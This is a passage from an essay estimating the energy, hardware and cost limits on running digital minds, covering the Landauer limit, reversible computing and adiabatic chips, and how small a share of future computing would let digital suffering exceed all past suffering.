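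An operation on an H100 therefore uses as much energy as about 900 of the signals on the 2030 roadmap. The practical floor limits the energy of each signal, but a better design might need fewer signals per operation. Design has mattered as much as smaller transistors in the past. Between 1997 and 2022, the efficiency of leading supercomputers rose about 40,000-fold, and Frank and Edwards attribute a factor of about 200 to the devices and another 200 to how engineers arranged them.

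### Is the brain already near the limit?

If evolution has already brought the brain close to the least energy that thought requires, no machine can run a mind on much less than 20 watts. The LessWrong post *Brain efficiency* argues that the brain is close to the limit for conventional computing. A brain, like a chip, has to represent its signals reliably amid thermal noise, which takes about 1 electronvolt per bit rather than the Landauer limit of 0.02 electronvolts. It also loses energy all along the fibres that carry its electrical signals.

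A brain uses about 20 watts, and Frank and Edwards estimate that its synapses receive about 700 trillion signals a second, so each signal takes about 2.9 × 10^-14 joules. If receiving a signal is roughly equivalent to one 8-bit operation, the H100 uses about six times as much energy as the brain for the same work. A tenfold improvement, about the most that Frank and Edwards expect from conventional chips, would reduce the energy per operation to 1.8 × 10^-14 joules. A mind that needed 10^15 such operations a second would then draw 18 watts before memory and cooling, which is close to what a brain uses.

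Critics of the post reply that this limit applies only to one kind of machine. Nothing in physics requires a machine to discard a signal's energy after using it, and moving a bit, unlike erasing it, has no minimum energy. They estimate that multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs no more than about 0.3 electronvolts, or 5 × 10^-20 joules, which is several hundred thousand times less than the brain uses for a single synaptic signal. The post's author accepts that the claim covers only conventional machines.

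Wolpert also expects neurons to be far from the Landauer limit, because they use a lot of complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come much closer, within about a factor of 100 of the limit.

How close the brain comes to the Landauer limit depends on how much computing happens inside each synapse. At the limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, or about 10 million bits for every signal that reaches a synapse. If a signal does little more than slightly raise or lower a neuron's voltage, the brain uses far more energy than the limit requires. The brain is near the limit only if the molecules in each synapse perform millions of useful operations per signal. Wolpert says that we are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes, and that applying Landauer's principle to it properly would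 take a large research project, because the brain constantly takes in new information and never reaches equilibrium.

On balance, the evidence favours the critics, but the post's narrower claim may matter more for the next few decades. Anyone running minds on conventional chips would probably have to pay for at least tens of watts per mind, unless the minds needed less computation than a brain seems to perform.

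### A mind on three milliwatts

Suppose engineers could build a machine that ran at the Landauer limit. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s and each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, the machine would erase 10^18 bits a second. At 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, it would use about 3 milliwatts, which is 7,000 times less than a brain uses and 350,000 times less than an H100 with its server and cooling. Running the mind for a year would take about 90,000 joules, roughly the food energy in a heaped teaspoon of sugar. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost a quarter of a cent. A one-gigawatt nuclear reactor could power 350 billion such minds, more than 40 times the present human population.

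The figure of 1,000 bits per FLOP is an assumption. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result turns 16 bits into 8, so the loss could be as low as about 8 bits. An ordinary chip loses far more, because the many gates involved in a multiplication all discard information along the way. The H100's 900 signals' worth of energy per operation suggests that 1,000 is about the right size for a conventional design, although some of that energy goes on moving data. The power needed rises in direct proportion to the number of bits erased and to the FLOP/s:

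| Bits erased per FLOP | Mind of 10^15 FLOP/s | Mind of 10^18 FLOP/s | Mind of 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 milliwatts | 30 milliwatts | 290 watts |
| 1,000 | 3 milliwatts | 3 watts | 29 kilowatts |
| 100,000 | 0.3 watts | 290 watts | 2.9 megawatts |

A mind running at 10^15 FLOP/s would have to erase about 7 million bits per FLOP before its minimum power use matched the brain's 20 watts. For very detailed emulations, the minimum is far above what a brain uses, even at 10 bits per FLOP. This is consistent with the limit because, as Wolpert points out, a brain gets some of its operations directly from its chemistry, which a digital computer has to simulate step by step. If feeling depended on such detail, the Landauer limit would force digital minds to use a lot of energy, at least on machines that erase bits as they go.

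For less detailed minds, physics supports the premise that every mind-year uses some minimum of resources, but the minimum is so low that it would hardly restrain anyone. Even this support depends on how many bits a mind must erase in a year. The Landauer limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase each bit at a given temperature, but not the number of bits erased. If engineers could keep reducing that number, as reversible computing attempts to do, the minimum energy for a mind-year could keep falling towards zero.

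## Reversible computing as a way to run minds on little energy

A machine that never erased a bit would not be subject to the Landauer limit. *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that Landauer thought of this in the 1960s but gave up on the idea because a computer that kept every intermediate result would soon fill its memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the memory without erasing it.

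### A gate that runs backwards

An AND gate can't be run backwards because it discards information about its inputs. The Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the starting state. DeBenedictis (2026) points out in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that no fundamental minimum is known for the heat such a gate gives off.

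Suppose a program has to check whether three bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It has two blank scratch bits to work with and a blank bit for the answer. If all three inputs are in fact 1, the memory changes like this:

| Step | Scratch bit 1 | Scratch bit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Apply the gate to a, b and scratch bit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Apply the gate to scratch bit 1, c and scratch bit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
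| 3. Copy scratch bit 2 into the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary machine would stop after two steps and later erase the scratch bits by overwriting them. The reversible machine takes five steps and erases nothing. Its scratch bits are blank again at the end, whatever the inputs were, so the next computation can reuse them.

Bennett showed that the same trick works for any program. The machine runs forwards while keeping a record of everything it would normally discard, copies the answer, and then runs backwards until the record is gone. The backward run, called uncomputing, roughly doubles the running time and leaves the copy as the only new thing in memory.

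The inputs are still there too. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that if the program runs again and new inputs replace the old ones, the machine has to erase the old ones. It could sometimes clear the inputs by working backwards from the answer, but for some functions that would take far too long.

### The price in time and memory

In Bennett's first version, the record grows in proportion to the length of the computation, which makes this version unworkable for running a mind. A mind that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and would otherwise discard 1,000 bits per FLOP adds 10^18 bits to the record every second, enough to fill the memory of about 1.6 million H100s.

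Bennett published a version that needs less memory in 1989. The machine saves a complete copy of its state, called a checkpoint, at intervals and recomputes whatever lies between. It can create or uncompute a checkpoint only while it still has the one before. To advance two segments, for example, it makes the first checkpoint, makes the second from the first, and then uncomputes the first, which takes three moves instead of two. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) note that when this pattern is applied to longer stretches, each extra checkpoint doubles the distance the machine can cover but nearly triples the number of moves. With room for 11 checkpoints it can cover 1,024 segments, but this takes up to 59,049 moves, or about 58 per segment.

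One copy of Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking-neuron model takes 8,000 terabytes, so 11 checkpoints would fill the memory of 1.1 million H100s. Compression should help a lot, since most synapses barely change from one moment to the next. Nobody knows whether a better method could avoid the extra time and memory. According to Condon and colleagues, every general method found so far increases time, memory or both more than proportionally.

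A reversible computer can often save energy by erasing something now and then. Suppose it has room for four checkpoints, each reversible move uses one unit of energy, and erasing a checkpoint uses eight. If it erases each checkpoint as soon as the next exists, each segment of the computation uses 9 units. If it instead advances four segments in nine reversible moves and then erases one checkpoint, the four segments use 17 units, or 4.25 each. Thumann and Soloveichik prove that the best schedule for a long computation always has this form, a reversible block followed by one erasure. If erasing uses less energy than a reversible move, the best block is a single segment and reversibility saves no energy.

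Each added checkpoint doubles the longest possible block. A machine with room for 22 checkpoints could cover about a million segments per erasure, at up to 3,300 moves per segment. A long-running machine with finite memory therefore has to erase something, but its owner can make erasures as rare as they like by buying more memory.

### Why a mind has to erase something

Bennett's method suits a program that takes an input, works on it without further input, and returns an answer, but a mind keeps running, takes in new information about the world, and forgets. In *Reversible Agents*, Hanson (1992) asked how much energy this requires, using the example of a robot in a maze.

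If the walls never move, the robot can search for food, record every measurement, eat, and then retrace its path, undoing each measurement as it goes. It returns to the start with a record that it has eaten, but not of where. To remember where, it has to keep some of the information, and because its memory is finite, it must eventually erase something to make room.

If the walls move unpredictably, the robot may be unable to retrace its path. It then holds a record of a maze that no longer exists, and it can remove that record only by erasing it. Hanson advises summarising quickly. When the robot reaches a dead end, it should undo its detailed measurements while they are still accurate and keep only a tag that marks the entrance as a dead end. Dead ends change less often than the exact positions of walls, and a tag has fewer bits to erase.

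An agent that runs forever in a finite memory must still use some energy to erase data. Hanson's design uses several computing units, half of them working forwards while the others reverse earlier work. After each "grand period" the agent compresses one register, meaning one stored copy of its state, and erases it. With ten units in five levels, for instance, it might erase one register every 1,024 cycles. Conversation uses less energy, because two agents that store their messages and keep roughly to the same schedule can later "unsend" them. Hanson suspected that sensing a changing world would use the most energy, but called the analysis preliminary.

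These energy requirements are small. Suppose a mind takes in 10 million bits a second through its senses and eventually erases them all. At the Landauer limit and room temperature, that takes about 3 × 10^-14 watts, a hundred-billionth of the 3 milliwatts it would need if it erased 1,000 bits per FLOP. Erasing a full checkpoint of the spiking-neuron model every second would take 0.2 milliwatts, compared with 3 watts if the model erased bits as it computed.

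A mind shut inside a simulation could avoid even this energy use. Hanson notes that if the maze followed a known deterministic law and the robot knew all of it, the robot would not need to waste any bits on observation. A computer that simulates both the maze and the robot meets this condition. An operator who sent nothing in and wanted no record out could run a scene for an hour, uncompute it by running it backward, and run it again without erasing anything. Whether the mind would also feel the backward run, and whether an exact repeat adds any suffering, are separate questions. An emulated person who learned, worked and talked to outsiders would need more erasures. A mind stuck in a loop would need the fewest, although the saving would be tiny compared with the price of the machine.

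### Why reversible machines still give off heat

Even a machine that erases nothing gives off some heat if it has to finish in a reasonable time. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed an imaginary computer that seemed to avoid this. Perfectly elastic billiard balls roll on a frictionless table, and their collisions carry out the logic. The computer needs energy only to set the balls rolling, and that energy could be recovered at the end. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) recounts Bennett's calculation that turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would vary the pull of gravity enough to randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Heat and vibration near the computer would do so much sooner.

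The owner could keep nudging the balls back into line, but this would give off heat, because correcting errors turns many possible wrong states into one right state, which erases information.

Bennett's alternative is to accept the noise and let the machine drift back and forth along its computation at random. With no forward push, it needs on the order of a trillion steps to get a million steps ahead, and even then it is unlikely to be at the finish when someone looks. A slight push solves both problems and uses much less energy per step than the Landauer limit. Norton's figure of 3 kT is the energy needed to make one particular step very likely to finish, but Bennett's machine may slip back at any step as long as it makes progress overall. Norton's objection still applies to reading the answer and to resetting the machine for the next run, and Condon and colleagues say Bennett's original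 scheme leaves out the energy needed for both.

*A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves how the heat a computer gives off depends on its speed, for any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings. In one example, a chemical computer, a molecule represents the state of the computation. It steps forward when it reacts with a "plus" molecule and back when it reacts with a "minus" one. With equal numbers of each, it makes no net progress. With a small surplus of plus molecules, the net speed and the heat given off per net step are both proportional to the surplus, so halving the surplus halves both.

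The limit for a whole machine follows in a few lines. Let each of N parts perform ν operations a second, and let each operation give off heat ην, where η is a constant that depends on the technology. Then:

1. The machine performs R = Nν operations a second.
2. Each part gives off ην × ν = ην² of heat a second, so the machine gives off Q = Nην².
3. Substituting ν = R/N gives Q = ηR²/N, and therefore R = √(QN/η).
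4. The number of parts N grows with the machine's volume V, but heat can leave only through its surface, so the largest possible Q grows with the area A.
5. R therefore grows as √(AV). For a sphere of radius r, A grows as r² and V as r³, so R grows as r^(5/2).

An ordinary machine gives off at least a fixed amount of heat per operation, however slowly it runs, so the number of operations it performs per second can grow only in proportion to its surface area A, or r². If the radius increases a hundredfold, the ordinary machine can perform 10,000 times as many operations per second, and the reversible one 100,000 times as many. The larger reversible machine has a million times as many parts as the smaller one, each running at a tenth of the speed.

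Quantum machines obey the same square-root rule. When the surroundings disturb a machine only weakly, checking it very often suppresses errors, but the machine's energy limits how often it can be checked, so the rule still holds. A perfectly isolated device could do better, since its losses can fall exponentially as it slows down, but Earley doubts that a large computer could be isolated that well. Gravity reduces the advantage for machines of astronomical size and eliminates it at about the size of the visible universe.

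Step 3 matters most for the argument from scarcity. It means that heat output multiplied by the number of parts must stay constant to keep the same number of minds running at the same speed. An owner can halve energy use by doubling the hardware, and can keep doing so without reaching a fixed minimum. The premise that every mind-year uses some minimum of resources therefore fails if energy is the only resource counted. It still holds if hardware counts too, because the owner can reduce energy use only by using more machines.

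### The cheapest speed

How slowly would an owner choose to run the hardware? Suppose an operation takes time τ. The circuit costs r per second to rent, energy costs p per joule, and the operation uses κ/τ joules, where κ is another constant of the technology. The operation then costs

rτ + pκ/τ

Running slower increases the hardware cost, rτ, and reduces the energy cost, pκ/τ. The total is lowest when its derivative, r − pκ/τ², is zero, at τ = √(pκ/r). Hardware and energy then cost √(rpκ) each, so an operation costs at least 2√(rpκ).

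If energy became a hundred times cheaper, the owner would run the circuits ten times faster, and each operation would cost a tenth as much. That only works until the circuits reach their top speed. Beyond that point, cheaper energy would not lower the hardware rent per operation. Even if energy were free, running a mind would still cost money because hardware would be scarce.

Slow hardware does not pay at present. Imagine a reversible chip with the price, speed and energy use of an H100, except that the energy per operation falls in proportion to its speed. For a mind of 10^15 FLOP/s, buying the hardware costs about $6,000 a year and electricity costs $880. Running at half speed would save $440 of electricity and require another $6,000 of hardware. The owner would do better to run the chip faster, if it could take it. As hardware gets cheaper, slower running starts to pay:

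| Hardware per mind-year at H100 speed | Electricity per mind-year at H100 speed | Cheapest speed | Total cost at cheapest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $880 | 2.6 times H100 speed | $4,600 |
| $880 | $880 | H100 speed | $1,760 |
| $60 | $880 | about a quarter | $460 |
| $0.60 | $880 | about a fortieth | $46 |

Between the first row and the last, hardware becomes 10,000 times cheaper, but a mind-year becomes only 100 times cheaper. If the price of computing keeps falling faster than its energy use, the second row could be a decade or two away. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) similarly concludes that partly reversible designs can cost less overall where energy is expensive compared with computing.

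Hanson reasons the same way in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of brain emulations. He expects owners of reversible computers to spend about as much on hardware as on energy and cooling. The cost of inflicting suffering on digital minds would fall in such an economy, but only with the square root of each improvement in hardware, so a fourfold improvement would halve the cost.

A mind can run at the same speed on slower circuits if more of them work in parallel. Earley told FirstPrinciples that this is why AI is a promising use. Halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work on half the power. Brain emulations should also suit this approach. The emulations discussed earlier update their neurons every tenth of a millisecond, and a chip running at 500 megahertz completes 50,000 cycles in that time. With enough circuits, each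 could run thousands of times slower and the mind would still run as fast as a living person's.

### Very slow minds

An owner could also slow down the mind itself. Many slow minds can take turns on the same processors, but each mind needs its own memory even while it waits.

Suppose a mind takes up 50 terabytes, the estimate for the population model, and storage costs an assumed $10 per terabyte per year. Storing the mind therefore costs $500 per calendar year. Renting the computation costs $17,500 per mind-year at 2026 prices. At human speed, the mind costs $18,000 per calendar year, nearly all of it for computation. At a thirty-fifth of human speed, it costs $1,000, half of it for memory. At a thousandth of human speed, it costs about $518, and slowing it further cannot reduce the total below $500.

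In *The Age of Em*, emulations retire by slowing down, because this makes them cheaper to keep until storage becomes the main cost. Slowing down suits someone who wants to still be around in a thousand years, but it is an expensive way to produce a lot of experience. At a thousandth of human speed, a mind-year takes a thousand calendar years and costs $517,500. Someone trying to cause as much suffering as possible on a limited budget would therefore avoid very slow minds.

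Leakage also limits how slowly it is worth running a real circuit. A transistor leaks a little current all the time, so the longer an operation takes, the more energy leaks away. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the energy per cycle as the sum of a term that shrinks as the circuit slows, a term that grows, and a fixed term that doesn't depend on speed. Even if hardware were free, slowing the circuit further would stop saving energy once the added leakage equaled the savings. Better transistors can make slower speeds worthwhile, but any particular chip still has a minimum energy per cycle.

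### Reversible chips so far

In 1992 Hanson expected ordinary progress to bring the energy of a logic operation down to about the Landauer limit by 2015, which would have made reversible computing a practical necessity, but that didn't happen.

Reversible logic may be useful long before chips approach the Landauer limit. A conventional chip wastes some energy when it charges a wire by connecting it suddenly to the full supply voltage, and wastes the rest when it later drains the charge to ground. An adiabatic chip raises the voltage gradually and then lets the charge flow back into the power supply. If raising the voltage takes a hundred times as long as the circuit's natural charging time, the loss is about 2% of the conventional one. But Thornton explains that the charge can flow back only if the circuit uncomputes its result. If the circuit erases the result instead, it loses the full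 energy of the signal, around a million times the Landauer limit. Today's engineers therefore want reversible logic to recycle charge, and the Landauer limit hardly matters to them.

The same penalty applies to the bits a mind must erase. At a million times the limit, erasing an 8,000-terabyte checkpoint every second would take about 180 watts instead of 0.2 milliwatts. Erasing it once a minute would take 3 watts, so Hanson's grand period would have to be reasonably long.

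About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, according to DeBenedictis. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle has been that the inductors, the coils that hold the recycled energy between cycles, lose too much of it.

The best-known recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire Computing, where Earley is chief technology officer and Michael Frank is a senior scientist. The chip combines simple reversible logic and an energy-recycling power supply on one piece of silicon, made with an ordinary 22-nanometre process. It runs at 500 megahertz and achieved a recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*.

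A factor of 1.77 means that 1.77 times as much energy passes through the logic in a cycle as is lost as heat, according to the definition in Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*. It does not mean that the chip gives back more energy than it uses. A conventional chip has a factor of 1 because it loses all the energy as heat. The share recovered is 1 minus 1 divided by the factor, so the capacitors, with a factor of 1.77, recovered 44%, and the adder, with a factor of 1.41, recovered 29%. The adder is the better guide because it computes something. Its result matches the roughly 30% saving that Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported from a test in August 2025.

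Both results fell short of Vaire's hopes. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that the company's simulations had predicted 50%, and Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire said its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Still, DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. The engineer Aatmesh Shrivastava was more cautious, because adiabatic chips are slow and adding more of them to compensate costs money.

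Vaire designed a second chip with more attention to the logic, aiming to compete with ordinary chips on speed, power and area. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as proof of concept, and by September Vaire had listed no results from the second chip on its website.

Other work from 2026 addresses particular obstacles. Engineers have mostly laid out adiabatic circuits by hand, but Thornton's RENESIS program converts ordinary designs into adiabatic ones automatically. Its optional extra passes improved 15 of 19 test circuits, typically saving about another 9%. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors that store more energy in less space. A single layer might be enough for the small chips that control quantum computers, but an AI chip like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

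*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, October 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that can flip using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy, about a million times less than today's chips use. But it works at −269°C, and even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. Including refrigeration, the advantage falls to a factor of about 13,000 at best.

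Reversible hardware would barely reduce the cost of running minds in 2026. A 29% saving on electricity would take about $255 off the $17,500 rent for running one mind for a year. If computing power per dollar keeps rising sevenfold every four years, waiting two weeks for cheaper chips would save more.

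## How small a share of future computing would exceed all past suffering

Even if a mind-year costs almost nothing, digital suffering could stay small if almost no computing went to it. The last step of the argument from scarcity, which goes from a finite amount of suffering to a small one, requires this to be true. How small the share of computing would have to be depends on how much suffering there has been so far, how many minds a civilisation could run at once, and for how long.

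### Five trillion human years

Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the brain of every human who has ever lived. He assumed 100 billion people living 50 years each, or 5 × 10^12 mind-years. Fifty years is a high estimate, because a large share of children died young for most of history.

Bostrom then multiplied by 30 million seconds per year and by 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. This gives 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations, but the paper prints 10^33 to 10^36, about 15 times too low. An earlier draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), mistakenly used 3 million seconds per year and printed a range ten times lower still. The published version corrected the number of seconds but kept the multiplication error. At the 10^15 FLOP/s used here for a mind, human history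 comes to about 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP.

The slip hardly affects Bostrom's conclusion. He writes that a computer the mass of a large planet, which by one rough estimate could perform 10^42 operations a second, could simulate all of human mental history using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. Correcting the multiplication raises this to up to 15 millionths.

Assuming that all five trillion past mind-years were spent suffering greatly overstates past suffering, since people also sleep, eat and enjoy themselves. But the overestimate favours the argument from scarcity, because it raises the total that future suffering would have to exceed. The comparison is also conservative because it counts a year of digital torment as no worse than an ordinary human year.

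### Adding the animals

Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk refers to all suffering on Earth, so if animals suffer, a measure that counts only humans omits most of that suffering. Animal numbers are known only roughly, and the figures below are round assumptions.

About 100 billion vertebrates are alive on farms at any time, mostly fish and chickens. If farms had held that many for a century, and an average of a billion for the 10,000 years before that, they would add 2 × 10^13 animal-years. Counting each animal-year as a full human year makes the total five times larger.

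Wild animals matter far more because they are so numerous and have existed for so long. If 10^14 wild vertebrates, mostly fish, had been alive at any given time over the past 500 million years, they would add 5 × 10^22 animal-years. A common estimate is that 10^19 insects are alive at once, which over 400 million years would add 4 × 10^27 animal-years.

| Who counts | Years of life so far | Compared with humans alone |
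|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Humans and farmed animals | 2.5 × 10^13 | 5 times |
| Wild vertebrates as well | 5 × 10^22 | 10 billion times |
| Insects as well | 4 × 10^27 | 800 trillion times |

Farmed animals raise the total by less than one order of magnitude, wild vertebrates by ten orders of magnitude, and insects by about fifteen. Counting a year of an ant's life as equal to a year of a person's is extreme, but it gives a useful upper estimate.

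### The threshold share

Suppose a civilisation can run N minds at once and does so for t years. It runs N × t mind-years in all. If a fraction f of its computing goes to minds that suffer, there are f × N × t mind-years of suffering. Let H be all the suffering of the past. Digital suffering equals it when

f × N × t = H, so f = H / (N × t)

This value of f is the threshold share. If a larger share of the civilisation's computing goes to suffering, digital suffering exceeds all suffering so far. If the threshold is above 1, the civilisation could not reach that total even by using all its computing.

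When energy is the limiting resource, N is the available power P divided by the power p that each mind needs, so f = Hp / (Pt). A tenfold increase in machine efficiency, available power or duration therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of ten.

The number of minds that must suffer to match human history is H/t, which falls as the duration t grows, whatever the civilisation's total capacity. Matching human history within a century takes 50 billion minds, within a million years 5 million, and within a billion years only 5,000. At the 10^15 FLOP/s estimate, a data centre with 5,000 H100s could run that many minds today if it had enough memory, but it would have to keep running for a billion years to match human history.

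### Four scales of computing

The forecast cited earlier puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. At one chip per mind, and ignoring memory requirements, these chips could run 40 million minds on about 40 gigawatts. If the chips ran nothing else, the minds would take 125,000 years to accumulate as many years of experience as all humans have lived so far.

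Waste heat limits how much computing could be done on Earth. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) allots digital people 1% of the roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the planet, or 1,700 terawatts, which is about 85 times the world's present energy use. Spread over the Earth's surface, this comes to 3.3 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the power came from nuclear reactors or satellites, all of it would be extra heat, and the planet would probably warm by two or three degrees. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they would take up land. So 1,700 terawatts is a reasonable round figure for what a civilisation that wanted to limit warming might use.

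The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, over two billion times as much as reaches the Earth. To capture it, a civilisation would have to surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Computers running on this power would also have to radiate it away as heat. At 300 K, each square metre of surface radiates about 460 watts, so they would need a radiating area of 8 × 10^23 square metres, 1.6 billion times the surface of the Earth. If they used as much energy per mind as an H100 does, they would run 4 × 10^23 minds. Assuming 16 kilograms for each chip and its share of the server, the hardware would weigh about as much as the Earth.

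Machines at the Landauer limit could run a mind on the 3 milliwatts calculated earlier, so the Sun could power about 10^29 minds, ignoring losses in converting sunlight. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a more cautious estimate of 10^25 minds per star, which Sotala and Gloor also cite. Its inputs would allow 10^26, however, because it assumes 10^42 operations a second around each star and its figures for a brain multiply to 10^16 operations a second.

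Nobody knows when anyone could build on this scale, which affects when the threshold falls but not how far it falls. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, expects superhuman AI systems to develop spacecraft that fly near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two of starting to invent new technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this prediction and replies that people should think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere.

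The last scale is every galaxy that a civilisation could reach. The universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything from Earth to catch them. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, put the edge of the reachable region at 14.5 billion light-years, and that edge is getting closer. An EA Forum page gives Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, and Arbital's is about 4 × 10^20. The calculation below uses 10^20 and assumes each star is as bright as the Sun. Most stars are dimmer, but an error of a factor of ten or a hundred makes little difference here.

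In the following table, H covers only humans, and computation runs for a century on today's chips, for a million years on Earth and for a billion years in space. "Present efficiency" means a kilowatt per mind.

| Scale | Power | Minds at present efficiency | Threshold share | Minds at the Landauer limit | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI chips | 40 GW | 4 × 10^7 | 1,250 (impossible) | 1.4 × 10^13 | 0.4% |
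| Earth | 1,700 TW | 1.7 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^-6 | 6 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^-12 |
| Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 4 × 10^23 | 10^-20 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-26 |
| Reachable galaxies | 4 × 10^46 W | 4 × 10^43 | 10^-40 | 1.3 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^-46 |

A share of 4 × 10^-26 is hard to picture. If every machine around the Sun ran suffering minds, together they would match the suffering in human history in about a nanosecond. No mind could feel anything in that time, so the comparison only illustrates the rate. Even if insects count in full, the threshold for the Sun at the Landauer limit is 3 × 10^-11, or one mind in 30 billion. Waiting for a colder universe would lower these shares, and discounting identical copies of a mind would raise them.

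High prices would offer almost no protection when the share is this small. A government can keep a crime rare by making it expensive, but not as rare as one in 10^25. To stay below the threshold, a civilisation would need something that stopped practically everyone, such as a ban it could enforce everywhere or machines that could not run suffering minds. In the 2001 draft, Bostrom takes much the same view of simulations of human history, each of which would repeat the whole of H. To prevent them, he writes, advanced civilisations would need both to agree that they are immoral and to have social structures able to stop people who wanted to run them anyway.

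### Why heat limits computing before speed does

These estimates assume that energy and heat limit computing. Quantum mechanics also limits the speed of computation, but a computer would overheat long before reaching that limit.

A computer performs an operation by changing from one physical state into another that can be told apart from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, showed that a system with average energy E, measured above its lowest possible energy, needs at least

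πħ / 2E

seconds for such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, which is 6 × 10^33 for each joule it holds. Physicists have since worked out which systems can reach the limit. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a system that has some chance of being in every one of its possible states can never quite do so. That applies to anything in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero.

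Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies the rule to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, the laptop would have 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²) and could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among more parts would not increase the total, because each part would have less energy and so run more slowly.

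If a FLOP takes about 1,000 of these elementary operations, the laptop could run 5 × 10^32 minds, a few thousand times as many as the machines around the Sun could. It would simulate all of human history in less than a trillionth of a second. *Simulation Inferences* similarly concludes that the laptop could run millions or billions of civilisations every second, even if Bostrom's estimate of the computation in human history is 100,000 times too low.

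Lloyd did not expect anyone to build the laptop. With all its matter turned into energy, its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also make errors, and removing them would release heat. Because its surface can radiate only a limited amount of heat, it would have to make fewer than one error in 10 billion operations. Even then it would need 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concludes that a real computer would have to run well below the maximum speed.

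Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter would have a lower maximum speed, about 10^40 operations a second, if each atomic nucleus stored a bit and the atoms interacted through their natural electric and magnetic forces. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reversible logic would reduce the heat, but only if the machine also ran more slowly.

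A computer can reuse the energy that the Margolus-Levitin limit requires it to hold. For a mind that needed 10^18 elementary operations a second, the minimum is less than 2 × 10^-16 joules. If each operation erased a bit, the same mind would turn 3 × 10^-3 joules into heat every second, over ten trillion times as much.

The planet-sized computer in Bostrom's paper has the same problem. The estimate of 10^42 operations a second depends on how much matter the machine contains. At one erased bit per operation, it would give off 3 × 10^21 watts, 17,000 times the sunlight reaching the Earth, so it would need a huge power supply and an equally huge cooling system. Bostrom also mentions the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would execute 10^21 instructions a second. If a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, as estimated, the cube could run a million minds.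 Its size does not include the power supply or the cooling, and at 1,000 erased bits per instruction it would give off at least 3 kilowatts.

*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* proposes tighter limits than Lloyd's. It lowers the laptop's maximum by three orders of magnitude if the laptop does many operations in parallel and by nine if it does them one after another. The lower limit is still 10^42 operations a second from one kilogram.

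### A finite ceiling

Limits like these do show that the total is finite. Sandberg and Manheim used them to argue that any decision can create only a finite amount of value, and the same reasoning applies to suffering. A civilisation can reach only a finite region of space and so collect only finite matter and energy. Within those bounds it can store only a finite amount of information, about 8 × 10^121 bits for the whole reachable universe by one estimate. The Margolus-Levitin limit caps how many times that information can change each second, and in standard cosmology the time available for computing is also finite.

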